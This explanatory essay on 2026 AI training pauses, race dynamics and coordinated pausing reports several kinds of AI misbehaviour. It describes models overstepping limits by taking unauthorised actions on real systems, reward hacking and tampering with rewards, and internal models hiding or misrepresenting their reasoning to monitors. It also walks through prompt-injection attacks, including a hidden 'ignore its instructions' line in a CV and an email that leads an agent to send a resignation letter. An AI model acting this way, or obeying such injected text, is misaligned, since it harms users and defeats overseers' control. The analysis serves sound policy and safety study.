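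Here OpenAI stopped because of how the model behaved in the laboratory, without needing a public accident. The laboratory results were enough because the people who saw them had the authority to withhold the model. Advocates of halting want warnings to work like this. But OpenAI stopped only the release, which did not by itself prevent it from using the model internally.

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November (Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, 2026). Customers therefore waited about a month longer than planned for a better model. It is unclear from the release how far OpenAI had solved the problem. Researchers may have removed the causes of the deception, or they may have trained the model until it passed the tests, which is the practice Yudkowsky and Soares criticise. Even a model that passes honestly may behave differently in situations its testers did not think of.

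### Did rivals stop too?

On 19 August, Axios reported in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) Anthropic's view that its safeguards prevent the misaligned behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Twelve days later, Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for unreleased models for several weeks. (A reinforcement learning environment is a set of tasks, with rewards, in which a model practises.) Several weeks is longer than twelve days, so the pause must have begun before Anthropic's statement to Axios.

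Anthropic paused the training because its Claude models had taken unauthorised actions on real computer systems during security tests. It reported three such incidents on 30 July, and the UK's AI Security Institute reported another on 4 August. Anthropic also stopped outside cyber tests of its unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. By the end of August it had resumed most of the training under new monitoring. Some environments were still paused, either until staff could review them by hand or until an improved monitor was ready.

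Some people in the industry credited the pauses to *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter in which more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to help build a way of slowing development if necessary. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Roon, a pseudonymous commentator who many believe works at OpenAI, as saying that the pauses might be the letter's first success. The companies themselves give more weight to the incidents. Anthropic says that OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face prompted the investigation in which Anthropic found its own problems. This is a good argument for disclosing faults, since it can lead competitors to look for similar ones.

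The two companies still made separate decisions, and outsiders could check very little. OpenAI disclosed its July pause on 18 August and announced the October restart three weeks after it happened. A rival that wanted to stop only if OpenAI did would have had no way to tell during those weeks whether OpenAI was paused. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step. He wanted predictable slowdowns that outsiders could verify across all the leading companies, and said serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing.

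In early September Nolan described Anthropic as the second of the leading companies to reveal a pause, which leaves out Google, Meta and xAI. Employees of Google DeepMind and Meta had signed the letter, but that didn't commit either company to stop anything. Google kept releasing models that autumn, and Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November was its fourth in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The same month, Elon Musk predicted that xAI's Grok 5 would overtake Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 within two or three months, the International Business Times UK reported.

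A late model from any of these companies would be weak evidence of a safety pause, because developers also miss dates when results are disappointing or chips are scarce. The delay would count as a halt only if the company held the model back because of a danger. A company could also have paused quietly, as Anthropic did for part of August.

### Anthropic's delay in November

Roon had hoped that next time the companies would slow down before losing control of anything. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, until at least January, to work on safety and security. According to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026), he stressed that no incident or credible fear of one had prompted the decision. He also promised to try a 14-day waiting period for each model that advances the frontier. As Lotz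 describes it, the waiting period covers only research to improve capabilities, so Anthropic could presumably still use the new model for safety research during that time.

Anthropic's pause comes earliest in a model's development. Anthropic is putting off creating a model, whereas OpenAI held back models it had already partly trained. But Anthropic's pause delays only one stage, and the company's research continues.

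Announcing a minimum length also makes it easier for others to see whether Anthropic keeps its word. But Lotz reports no test that the company must pass before it begins training, so the complaint that Anthropic called for a slowdown without exit criteria also applies to its own delay. Anthropic did set exit criteria in the spring, when it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and required each team to meet strict conditions before returning to its old job.

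OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, responded the same day with an essay. They proposed shared safety standards for more powerful models and limits, which would change over time, on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Lotz mentions no matching delay to OpenAI's training. Anthropic is free to shorten its own delay, and developers have weakened voluntary safety commitments before ("Does competition put systems into use with problems unsolved?"). Amodei wants a law imposing a longer wait on everyone ("What has to be stopped, and who can stop it?").

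### Why the companies started again

| Pause | What stopped | How long | Basis for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–August | Reinforcement learning on its newest models | Two weeks, but until 28 August for the largest run | Better containment and monitoring, with some evidence of better alignment |
| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models | Several weeks | Better monitoring, with its alignment investigation unfinished |
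| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models | About six days | Tighter containment and no internet access |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Release of one model | About a month, until its successor came out | A different model met the company's standards |
| Anthropic, November | Pre-training of its next model | At least six weeks | Not yet resumed |

In the three training pauses that have ended, the companies restarted mainly because they had better ways to contain and monitor their models. Anthropic acknowledges that containment and monitoring can catch a dangerous action but don't address why the model took it.

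Its preliminary investigation partly answers that question by identifying two faults. One was motivated reasoning, in which models told they were in a simulation may have interpreted evidence of the real internet in a way that let them keep believing they were in a simulation. The other was a willingness to do harm in order to complete a narrow task. Nolan reports that Redwood Research reached a similar view of OpenAI's agents. It thought they were chasing high scores and found no sign of a longer-term scheme.

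Both companies suspect that reinforcement learning contributed. A model can learn to earn its reward without doing the task properly, which is called *reward hacking*, and a badly built environment makes this more likely. Anthropic tested this by training a model on 80 real environments in which models could cheat or had done so. In simulations, that model attacked outside systems and tampered with its own rewards. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave as much. This is good evidence that bad environments can cause serious misbehaviour, although Anthropic doesn't think they were the only cause of its own incidents.

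A pause can be used to work on a suspected cause of misalignment. In April, before any of the public incidents, Anthropic froze all changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month. Staff rebuilt the system and rechecked the environments. They flagged more than 10% of those in use for faults such as reward hacking or broken tasks, and put these back only after repairing them. No other pause of 2026 addressed a suspected source of misalignment so directly, and it required no new science, only time and a willingness to delay the people adding environments. But reviewers still dismissed some correct alarms, and other flaws escaped detection. Anthropic suspects that these imperfections contributed to the incidents it reported in July.

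Whether better containment is a good enough reason to resume depends on what the model is for. Biologists in 1975 were right to resume work once they had containment, because the bacteria could stay in the laboratory. AI companies, however, train agents so that customers can connect them to the internet and give them work. Improvements such as offline training can at best protect outsiders while the model is being made, and the problem returns when someone uses it.

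There is a reasonable case for the companies' short pauses. The incidents had done little harm, and researchers need capable models to study what went wrong. OpenAI said in August that it was moving safety and alignment work to its more secure systems first, so the pause didn't have to delay all research equally. A longer stop might have taught OpenAI little more about containment, since people find many gaps only by running models against the defences. If the next generation is only slightly more dangerous, stopping for a week or two after each discovery could work for some time. It would fail if the first serious sign of a fault were a catastrophe, or if the companies got used to restarting without resolving the cause.

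The pauses were also much shorter than the halt in the toy model. OpenAI's two training pauses lasted about 20 days in all. If they had been complete halts with safety research at full speed, they would have supplied 1.4% of the 48 months of work missing in that example. Even so, OpenAI says the security work behind its summer slowdown was costly and delayed its research ("What does a halt cost?").

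### How much time did they gain?

Nobody can observe what would have happened without the pauses, so any estimate of the delay they caused has to come from a model. Lifland used an AI Futures Project model to estimate the effects of Anthropic's November measures and Amodei's proposed law. That assessment includes no comparable figures for the summer pauses.

Putting off pre-training by six weeks delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, according to the model. The delay is much shorter than six weeks because research and development continue in the meantime, and the training run can then benefit from what Anthropic's researchers have learned. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay.

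He estimates how long waiting periods would delay two milestones. The first is a *Superhuman AI Researcher*, which the group defines as AI that matches the best humans at AI research and so could fully automate it. The second is a *Top-Expert-Dominating AI*, which could automate nearly all white-collar jobs. If Anthropic's 14-day wait applied throughout the period when AI is rapidly speeding up its own development, it would delay the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

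The second milestone moves further, presumably because each new generation of models has to wait before it can be used to help build the next, and these delays add up. A two-week waiting period can therefore achieve more than a six-week delay to one training run, because it recurs with each generation and keeps the newest model out of the research where it would be most useful.

In the toy model, these are mild slowdowns. If the second milestone were 12 months away, four more weeks would give a k of about 1.08. The 60 to 90 days in Amodei's proposal would give a k of 1.3 to 1.4. The example needed a k of 5, even if the measure took effect immediately.

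The estimates also depend on favourable assumptions. To get 60 to 90 days, Lifland assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model. Amodei proposed it only for models with significantly greater capabilities, so a developer might avoid some of the waiting by improving its models in small steps. The 14-day figures depend on Anthropic continuing, for the whole period, a practice it has promised only as an experiment. If a competitor a month behind Anthropic does not wait, it could reach the second milestone at about the same time, and the rest of the world would gain less than the full four weeks.

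Lifland says the figures for the longer wait are highly uncertain, since they are medians of wide ranges. They also come from a group that wants a much longer halt and so has reason to find small measures inadequate. But the direction of the results, if it can be trusted, is still a reason to prefer a waiting period to a delay in pre-training, and a long wait to a short one.

Lifland also sees the 14-day wait as useful practice, a benefit that the modelled delay leaves out. Anthropic will have to decide which models count as advancing the frontier, which research they may not be used for, and how to stop its staff from using them for it. A government that later wanted to turn a routine wait into a halt would need to answer the same questions, and it would be better to have the answers before a warning than to use up warning time working them out.

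## Does competition put systems into use with problems unsolved?

The pauses of 2026 lasted days or weeks, and a leading company can hope to make up that time. A halt of several years would be a far greater loss, and many people doubt that any developer would accept it while its rivals carried on. They expect companies to keep using systems they know to be faulty.

### Why waiting looks like a bad deal

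Suppose a company has a model with a fault that nobody can fix yet, and believes that using it carries a 1% chance of a disaster costing the world $10 trillion. The expected harm is $100 billion. But the company's shareholders can't lose more than the company is worth, say $1 trillion, so they expect to lose only $10 billion. If waiting for a fix would cost them $20 billion in sales, waiting would be a loss for them even though it would benefit the world.

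A developer sees less reason to delay launching a faulty model if a rival is about to launch one with the same fault, because waiting would postpone the danger by only a few weeks. Economists call this a collective action problem, since every developer can reason this way even if all would prefer that everyone waited.

"Someone else will do it anyway" is often a poor excuse for releasing a risky model. A company that is a year ahead of everyone else can remove the danger for a year by waiting. If two models each carry an independent 1% chance of disaster, a company that withholds one of them roughly halves the total risk, even if its rival releases the other. The excuse is valid only when the rival's model would do the same damage by itself.

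### A race that rewards carelessness

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turns this kind of reasoning into a mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

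A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a working AI and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival builds a working AI, the payoff is 1 − e, where e is the *enmity* between the teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. µ is how much skill matters compared with risk-taking, so when µ is large, a team gains little by cutting corners.

Take five teams with e = 1 and µ = 2, none of which knows how capable it or anyone else is. Suppose they have all settled on s = 0.4, and one of them considers lowering its safety by 0.01. This raises its chance of winning by 0.01/µ, or half a percentage point. Winning is worth 0.4 more to it than losing, so it gains 0.002. But the team wins one time in five, and when it does, its AI is now one percentage point more likely to cause a disaster, which costs it 0.002. The gain and the loss cancel out,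 so no team has a reason to change. With n teams, this balance comes at

s = µ/(en)

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. Five teams that could all have chosen to be completely safe therefore end up with a 60% chance of disaster.

With two teams, each expects to win half the time and so bears more of the cost of its own carelessness. Both then choose complete safety. The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster when µ = 2:

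| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Less enmity between teams always reduces the danger, and having fewer teams usually does too. Armstrong and colleagues found an exception when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when more teams are racing.

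More surprisingly, the danger is lowest when the teams know nothing. When everyone's capability is public, the most capable team always wins, but the runner-up limits how careful it can be. If the leader is ahead by Δ, the runner-up can overtake only by choosing a safety level more than Δ below the leader's, and it will think this worthwhile if the leader's safety is above Δ/e. The leader therefore keeps its safety down to Δ/e. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.2, the leader has an 80% chance of causing a disaster.

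Amodei makes a similar argument about countries. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that he wrote that American companies' lead over authoritarian regimes limits how much democracies can slow down. If they slowed more, he argued, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead.

### Does openness make a race worse?

The result that public information makes races more dangerous depends on the assumption that even the smallest lead guarantees a win. If it held more generally, it would weaken the case for companies disclosing their incidents and progress. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) studied a race between two states in which a lead only improves the odds of winning. They call the size of this improvement the *decisiveness* of the race.

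When the two states learn each other's capabilities, they may compete less if they are far apart, or neglect safety to get ahead if they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public information about capabilities is more dangerous than private information when decisiveness is high, and less dangerous otherwise.

Leading in frontier AI hasn't been very decisive so far. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, describes how Google started slowly, caught up enough that some people thought it was pulling away, and then fell behind again. That would change if AI began to improve itself quickly, since a lead of a few weeks could then grow too large for anyone to close. Openness about capabilities may therefore be safer now than later.

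### When safer technology leads to more risk

Making a technology safer can also make a race more dangerous. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, modelled when states deploy a technology before they have learned how to minimise its risks. They found that if rivals are holding back the riskiest technologies, work to make those technologies safer does less good than expected and can even do harm, because the rivals respond by taking more risk. This is called *risk compensation*.

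Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose two states can each use a mild version of a technology, with a 2% chance of disaster, or a powerful version, with a 30% chance. Both think 30% is too high and use the mild version, so the total risk is about 4%. Researchers then halve the powerful version's risk to 15%. If that is low enough for both states to switch to it, the total risk rises to about 28%. If the researchers had cut the powerful version's risk to 1%, both states would still have switched, but the total would have fallen to about 2%.

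The worry is therefore about partial fixes. OpenAI and Anthropic restarted training in 2026 because they had better containment and monitoring, and the same improvements might make them willing to train something more dangerous. This isn't a good argument against safety research on systems that companies already use at full strength, because those companies aren't holding back anything riskier.

In the model of Stafford and colleagues, if the rivalry is moderate or the state that is behind is weak, that state doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up. If the two states are bitter enemies and it is close behind, it cuts corners to gamble on winning, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. But in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a close race between teams that know each other's capabilities is the most dangerous kind. So there is no general theoretical answer to whether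 a leader makes the world safer by letting a rival catch up, though both models imply that hostility is dangerous.

### What the models leave out

The percentages in these models illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. Armstrong and colleagues assume a single winner, whereas AI companies sell competing systems at the same time, and a company in third place can still earn a great deal. The teams in their model also choose only once, make no agreements, and face no regulators, courts or customers.

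Teams in the model can also make their systems completely safe by going more slowly. A team with an unsolved problem can be completely safe only by not finishing, so in this respect the model may understate the temptation to go ahead.

Much depends on the value of e. A chief executive who thinks a disaster could kill everyone should put e far below 1 for a rival company, since losing a market is far less bad than dying. Some owners have even less reason to care who wins. Microsoft and Amazon are both large investors in OpenAI and in Anthropic, and Siegler reports that the heads of both have said they are comfortable with others taking the lead, though he notes that this is easy to say for someone who owns part of the leaders. Between governments, e may be much higher. Amodei rejects a pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must be stopped from building AI first, and someone who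 holds that view strongly will accept considerable risk to win.

### Prompt injection

The models show how a race could lead careful people to act carelessly, but not whether this happens at AI companies. *Prompt injection* is an attack in which someone hides instructions in text that an AI agent will read. It is a good test case because companies have put agents into wide use without a fix for it.

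*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written in December 2025 by David C, an official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why prompt injection may never be fixed. It gives the example of a recruiter who uses a language model to score job applications. One candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve them for interview. The model may follow the hidden instruction because it receives the recruiter's request and the CV as one stretch of text and predicts what comes next, with nothing inside it that separates instructions from data.

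An older attack on websites, SQL injection, exploits a similar confusion in databases. Programmers can prevent it by sending the database its commands and data separately. David C says language models have no such separation to enforce, and that developers can only make attacks rarer and less harmful. He suggests that if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model.

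OpenAI had already released a product with this weakness. Its ChatGPT Atlas browser came out in October 2025, according to ITPro's *OpenAI says prompt injection attacks are a serious threat for AI browsers*. In agent mode, Atlas reads web pages and clicks and types for the user. In December, OpenAI wrote in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) that prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

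The same post describes a successful attack in which the attacker sends the user an email containing hidden instructions. When the user later asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent comes across the email and follows the instructions, sending the user's chief executive a letter of resignation.

OpenAI found this attack itself, using a model it had trained by reinforcement learning to attack its browser. The model tries an injection in a simulator, revises it based on the agent's reasoning and actions, and tries again. It found methods that OpenAI's human testers had missed, including some that led the agent through dozens or hundreds of harmful steps. OpenAI trained the agent to resist these methods and gave all Atlas users the new version. It also left users to manage part of the remaining risk, advising them to stay logged out of websites where possible, give narrow instructions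 and check the agent's actions before confirming them.

Other companies were selling or giving away products similar to Atlas. Gizmodo's *OpenAI's outlook on AI browser security is bleak* lists Opera's Neon and Perplexity's Comet. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, reports that experts called the risks "a feature not a bug", and that OpenAI's statement raised doubts about whether agents could ever work safely across the open web. OpenAI expected to spend years on the problem, but in late 2026 companies are still offering agents that read text from strangers, and the agents can do much more than they could a year ago.

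This case is good evidence that developers will release a system with a known fault and no fix in sight, but weaker evidence that competition made them do it. A company with no rivals might also have released Atlas, because people find agents useful and the harm from most attacks is modest. OpenAI compares prompt injection to online scams, which nobody has eliminated either, and few people think banks should have waited for that before offering services online. Competition probably affected the timing of the release more than the decision to release, because with rival browsers on the market, waiting another year to strengthen the defences would have been expensive.

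The history of SQL injection suggests that even a fix might not have changed much. Hackers first described the attack in the 1990s, but David C says attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on databases and few had protected them. Safer defaults became normal only after about a decade of breaches. He fears the same will happen with AI.

### Safety promises that depend on rivals

Competition has a more visible effect on what companies promise. In 2023 Anthropic published a policy that set out the safeguards required at each level of AI capability. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which required Anthropic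 to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind. Anthropic was therefore promising to halt if it had no fix, whatever other companies did.

Anthropic dropped this commitment on 24 February 2026. The introduction to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, it argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic doesn't commit to following the industry recommendations on its own.

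An appendix sets out what the company will do in three situations involving its most capable models:

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk | Match or exceed their overall safety, and delay until it can |
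| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The appendix contains no promise to delay in a close race against a careless competitor, when the danger may be greatest. Under the commitment for a company in the lead, Anthropic would be careful for as long as its lead lasted, much like the leader in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. That lead might not last long, since the top American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

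The commitment to match careful competitors is more promising. It requires a way for developers to check what their rivals are doing ("Could rival companies and countries be held to a halt?"). If they could check and all made the same promise, each would have a reason to be careful because the rest were. But if they all waited for someone else to go first, none would have to delay anything.

Anthropic's list of changes to its policy runs through version 3.3, which took effect in May 2026, and includes no revision to the commitments about competitors. In April the company clarified that it remains free to pause even when the policy doesn't require it.

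In April 2025, OpenAI said it might adjust its safety requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. These conditions make it harder to use a rival's behaviour as a pretext, but OpenAI itself would decide whether it had met them.

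### Why Anthropic changed its policy

Competition was only part of the explanation. Anthropic (2026) said in its announcement that its capability thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the findings were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

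Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but the results were too uncertain to be persuasive, and American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Some of the safeguards might also be impossible for one company to achieve alone. The think tank RAND has described security strong enough to stop the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible", and thinks it will probably require help from the national security community. Anthropic could have kept its old promise by defining the future safeguards to be easy to meet, but said this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

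An Anthropic executive gave TIME a blunter reason, saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments, and that some concluded no AI company's safety promises were worth anything. Many now expected Anthropic to make some effort on safety, but not enough to interfere much with its business. He also asked why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic couldn't.

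Anthropic strengthens the critics' case by admitting that no careless competitor had yet forced it to choose between pausing and falling behind. It gave up the promise because it expected to face that choice, which suggests that a promise to halt unilaterally can fail before anyone tests it. In Anthropic's defence, a company that expects to break a promise under pressure does less damage by saying so early, since nobody then relies on it. Anthropic also made its later pauses without any rule requiring them, but a company can end a voluntary pause whenever it likes.

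Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for when AI assistance doubles the pace of progress in AI capabilities. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a stock-market filing of 10 November in which Anthropic said it had met this threshold, based on what it expects from future models, not what it has observed in current ones. The old policy required a company to pause if it crossed a threshold without the matching safeguards. Under version 3.0, Anthropic must respond with ambitious security research, fuller records of its AI development, systematic alignment tests of its models and a risk report that outsiders review. It has to delay only if one of its commitments about competitors applies.

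These duties have some substance. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October the company completed one of its safety goals, an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons safeguards, almost three months early. But a company can meet goals like this while continuing to build more dangerous models. The new goals only require safety work to happen alongside development, which no longer has to wait for safety as it did under the old promise.

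### Keeping the most capable models inside

A developer can still use a model that it considers too unsafe to release. Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published in Axios on 24 November. Mills reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. The sources said the models have been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests, and that some hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them.

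Researchers haven't found a technical solution. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models. According to Mills, employees are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use. The companies could then sell products for fields such as science and mathematics without releasing the models to the public.

Competition gives a company that keeps a model off the market a reason to continue using it internally. The company already gives up revenue by not selling the model, and if it stopped using it internally too, it would also risk falling behind its rivals. A rival that suspects the model is being used this way has a reason to do the same, which could lead to a race that the public can hardly see.

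Keeping a model internal reduces the chance that a criminal will use it to make a weapon, but it does less about misalignment. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that for some kinds of misalignment, catastrophic harm is more likely to come from the company's own use of a model than from customers' use. Models inside an AI company may be able to influence how their successors are trained and tamper with the evidence people use to judge whether those successors are safe.

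The Axios report is limited evidence because its sources are anonymous, two dozen people are a small fraction of the two companies' staff, and worried employees are probably more willing to talk to a reporter. But these employees know the models far better than outsiders do. Some of them fear that executives will choose profits over safety, a prediction the companies dispute. OpenAI says its new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic says it may hold back even when this is costly.

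### Can competition make companies safer?

The companies can point to some expensive decisions as evidence of caution. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September, and Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on 30 November that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models. Berkowitz reports that Sam Altman ruled out a stock-market listing for OpenAI in 2026 because the company had too much safety work to do. Such decisions are better evidence than statements of concern, but they aren't conclusive. Siegler mentions cynics who suspected in August that the companies were short of computing power, wanted to control their spending or hoped to keep newcomers out.

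Endorsing a slowdown is easier than carrying one out. On 12 September Amodei called for pacing, and within nine hours Elon Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had endorsed the idea. Competitors in a collective action problem would probably say this sincerely, since each would like everyone to slow down. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise their call was a bid to write regulations in their own favour. His dare is a reasonable test of whether the companies will stop without being forced to, and so far they have done so only briefly. It is not a fair test of their sincerity, because a company can sincerely want a joint slowdown and still refuse to slow down alone.

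Amodei thinks competition can also improve safety, through what he calls a "Race to the Top". A company shows that a responsible practice is possible, and recruits, customers and journalists then press its rivals to adopt it. He stresses that he doesn't mean hurrying to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. When people join Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

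Some independent evidence supports this. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of Anthropic's first policy in 2023. Some companies also adopted filters similar to Anthropic's against biological weapons, and governments in California, New York and the EU began to require published safety frameworks. Other pressures probably contributed, but setting an example at least didn't put Anthropic at an obvious disadvantage.

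The method seems to work best for precautions that put a company at little disadvantage, such as publishing a framework or adding a filter. A long halt would give its rivals time to overtake it. Anthropic's commitment to copy better safeguards is similarly limited to those it could adopt at a cost no higher than its competitor's. Imitation also doesn't always raise standards, because other companies have less reason to make a strict promise when the company best known for one abandons it.

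Amodei also acknowledges that a leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, but its lead also speeds up the whole field. He says Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission, and he believes its record justifies the strategy. Outsiders can't easily check whether it does, because nobody knows how fast the industry would have moved without Anthropic.

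Customers and courts reward some kinds of caution. A business whose agent sent its accounts to a thief might sue the developer or choose another supplier, so developers have a commercial reason to reduce prompt injection. This pressure works when victims notice the harm, can trace it and can put a price on it. It works badly for catastrophes, because a company worth $1 trillion can't pay damages of $10 trillion, and a customer who chooses the most capable agent bears very little of the risk the agent creates for everyone else.

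### Would companies accept a catastrophic risk?

Companies that tolerate prompt injection wouldn't necessarily tolerate a fault that might kill millions of people. Most injection attacks do limited damage, and developers can use each one to improve their defences before the next. Launching Atlas didn't endanger the lives of anyone at OpenAI. OpenAI reacted very differently to the attack on Hugging Face, which it thought was more serious.

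However, the harm a fault can do depends on what the system can do. David C tells designers to assume that a successful attacker could do anything the agent's tools allow. A fault that can't do much damage in an agent that only drafts emails could do a great deal in one that runs a power company's software. People can end up with a catastrophic risk they never decided to accept by tolerating a small one and then giving the agent a few more permissions each month.

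Decision-makers have also gone ahead when they thought a catastrophe was possible but unlikely. Emery-Xu and colleagues recall that Edward Teller, a physicist on the American atomic bomb project, feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. He privately urged the government to delay for more calculations and tests. His colleagues showed that this was very unlikely, though some worried until the first test in July 1945. The government had continued partly because it didn't know how close Germany was to a bomb, but it still went ahead with the test two months after Germany surrendered.

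Before the first nuclear test, physicists calculated whether it could ignite the atmosphere, and they understood the physics well enough to trust the result. AI developers have nothing comparable. Even with a laboratory trial, Anthropic couldn't determine whether its models had crossed a threshold for biological risk. Under that much uncertainty, a company can use a dangerous system without being reckless if its managers believe the more reassuring estimate, as American aviation officials did when they let the 737 MAX keep flying. Competition gives managers a strong reason to believe it.

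## Could rival companies and countries be held to a halt?

A developer would lose much less by stopping if it knew its rivals were stopping too, which is why most advocates of a halt want a joint one. The parties would have to agree on what triggers the halt, and each would need good evidence that the others had stopped.

### Coordinated pausing

In *Coordinated pausing* (2023), Alaga and Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI proposed such a scheme for companies. It starts with tests of frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding security flaws or helping to design a biological weapon. When a model fails, its developer stops training it, withholds it and similar models from release, restricts access to similar models already in use, and publishes no related research. The developer or a third party informs competitors, who do the same with their own similar models.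 During the pause, the developer isolates the model, investigates why it failed and adds safeguards. Work resumes when the model meets a safety standard, which might be stricter than the one it failed.

Under the scheme, one company's warning makes all of them halt, even if nobody has a fix yet. Unlike a general moratorium, the halt begins only when a test finds a danger. But the paper doesn't settle which results count as a failure or which models count as similar, and companies would argue hardest about those definitions when a pause was about to cost them money. The paper also focuses on models' capabilities, while the incidents of 2026 also involved how models tended to behave. Alaga and Schuett do allow that alignment tests could also trigger a pause.

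They describe four versions:

| Version | Who checks compliance | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Whistleblowers and the public | Nobody can enforce it |
| Contract between developers | The developers themselves | A company can pay the penalty and carry on |
| One auditor for all developers | The auditor | Companies may not trust one auditor with so much power |
| Legal requirement | A regulator | It needs new laws or regulations |

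Alaga and Schuett think the single auditor balances what would work and what companies might accept well. If each company chose its own auditor, a company that was falling behind might try to trigger a pause to catch up.

In September 2026, Anthropic promised outside evaluators permanent access to its systems, similar to an employee's, so they could verify its safety measures. If its competitors admitted the same evaluators, they would have much of what they need to act as a shared auditor for the industry, but they would still lack the authority to order a pause.

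### The competition-law problem

American and European law both restrict agreements between rivals to limit output, so competitors who agree to hold back a product can look like a cartel. A good motive is not enough to make such an agreement legal. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, rejecting the society's defence that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work.

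A court might treat an AI pause more leniently, since the companies would be waiting for a safety test rather than protecting their prices. But the companies' lawyers would have to advise them before any court had ruled, and waiting for a ruling could use up the warning time.

Alaga and Schuett suggest that each company could sign a separate agreement with a third party, such as the shared auditor or the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. They expect this to avoid the problem, though they say they aren't experts in competition law. Separate agreements may be less safe than they hope, because American courts ruled against Apple for using separate contracts with several publishers to organise a joint increase in e-book prices. A coordinated pause similarly depends on each company knowing that the others will join in.

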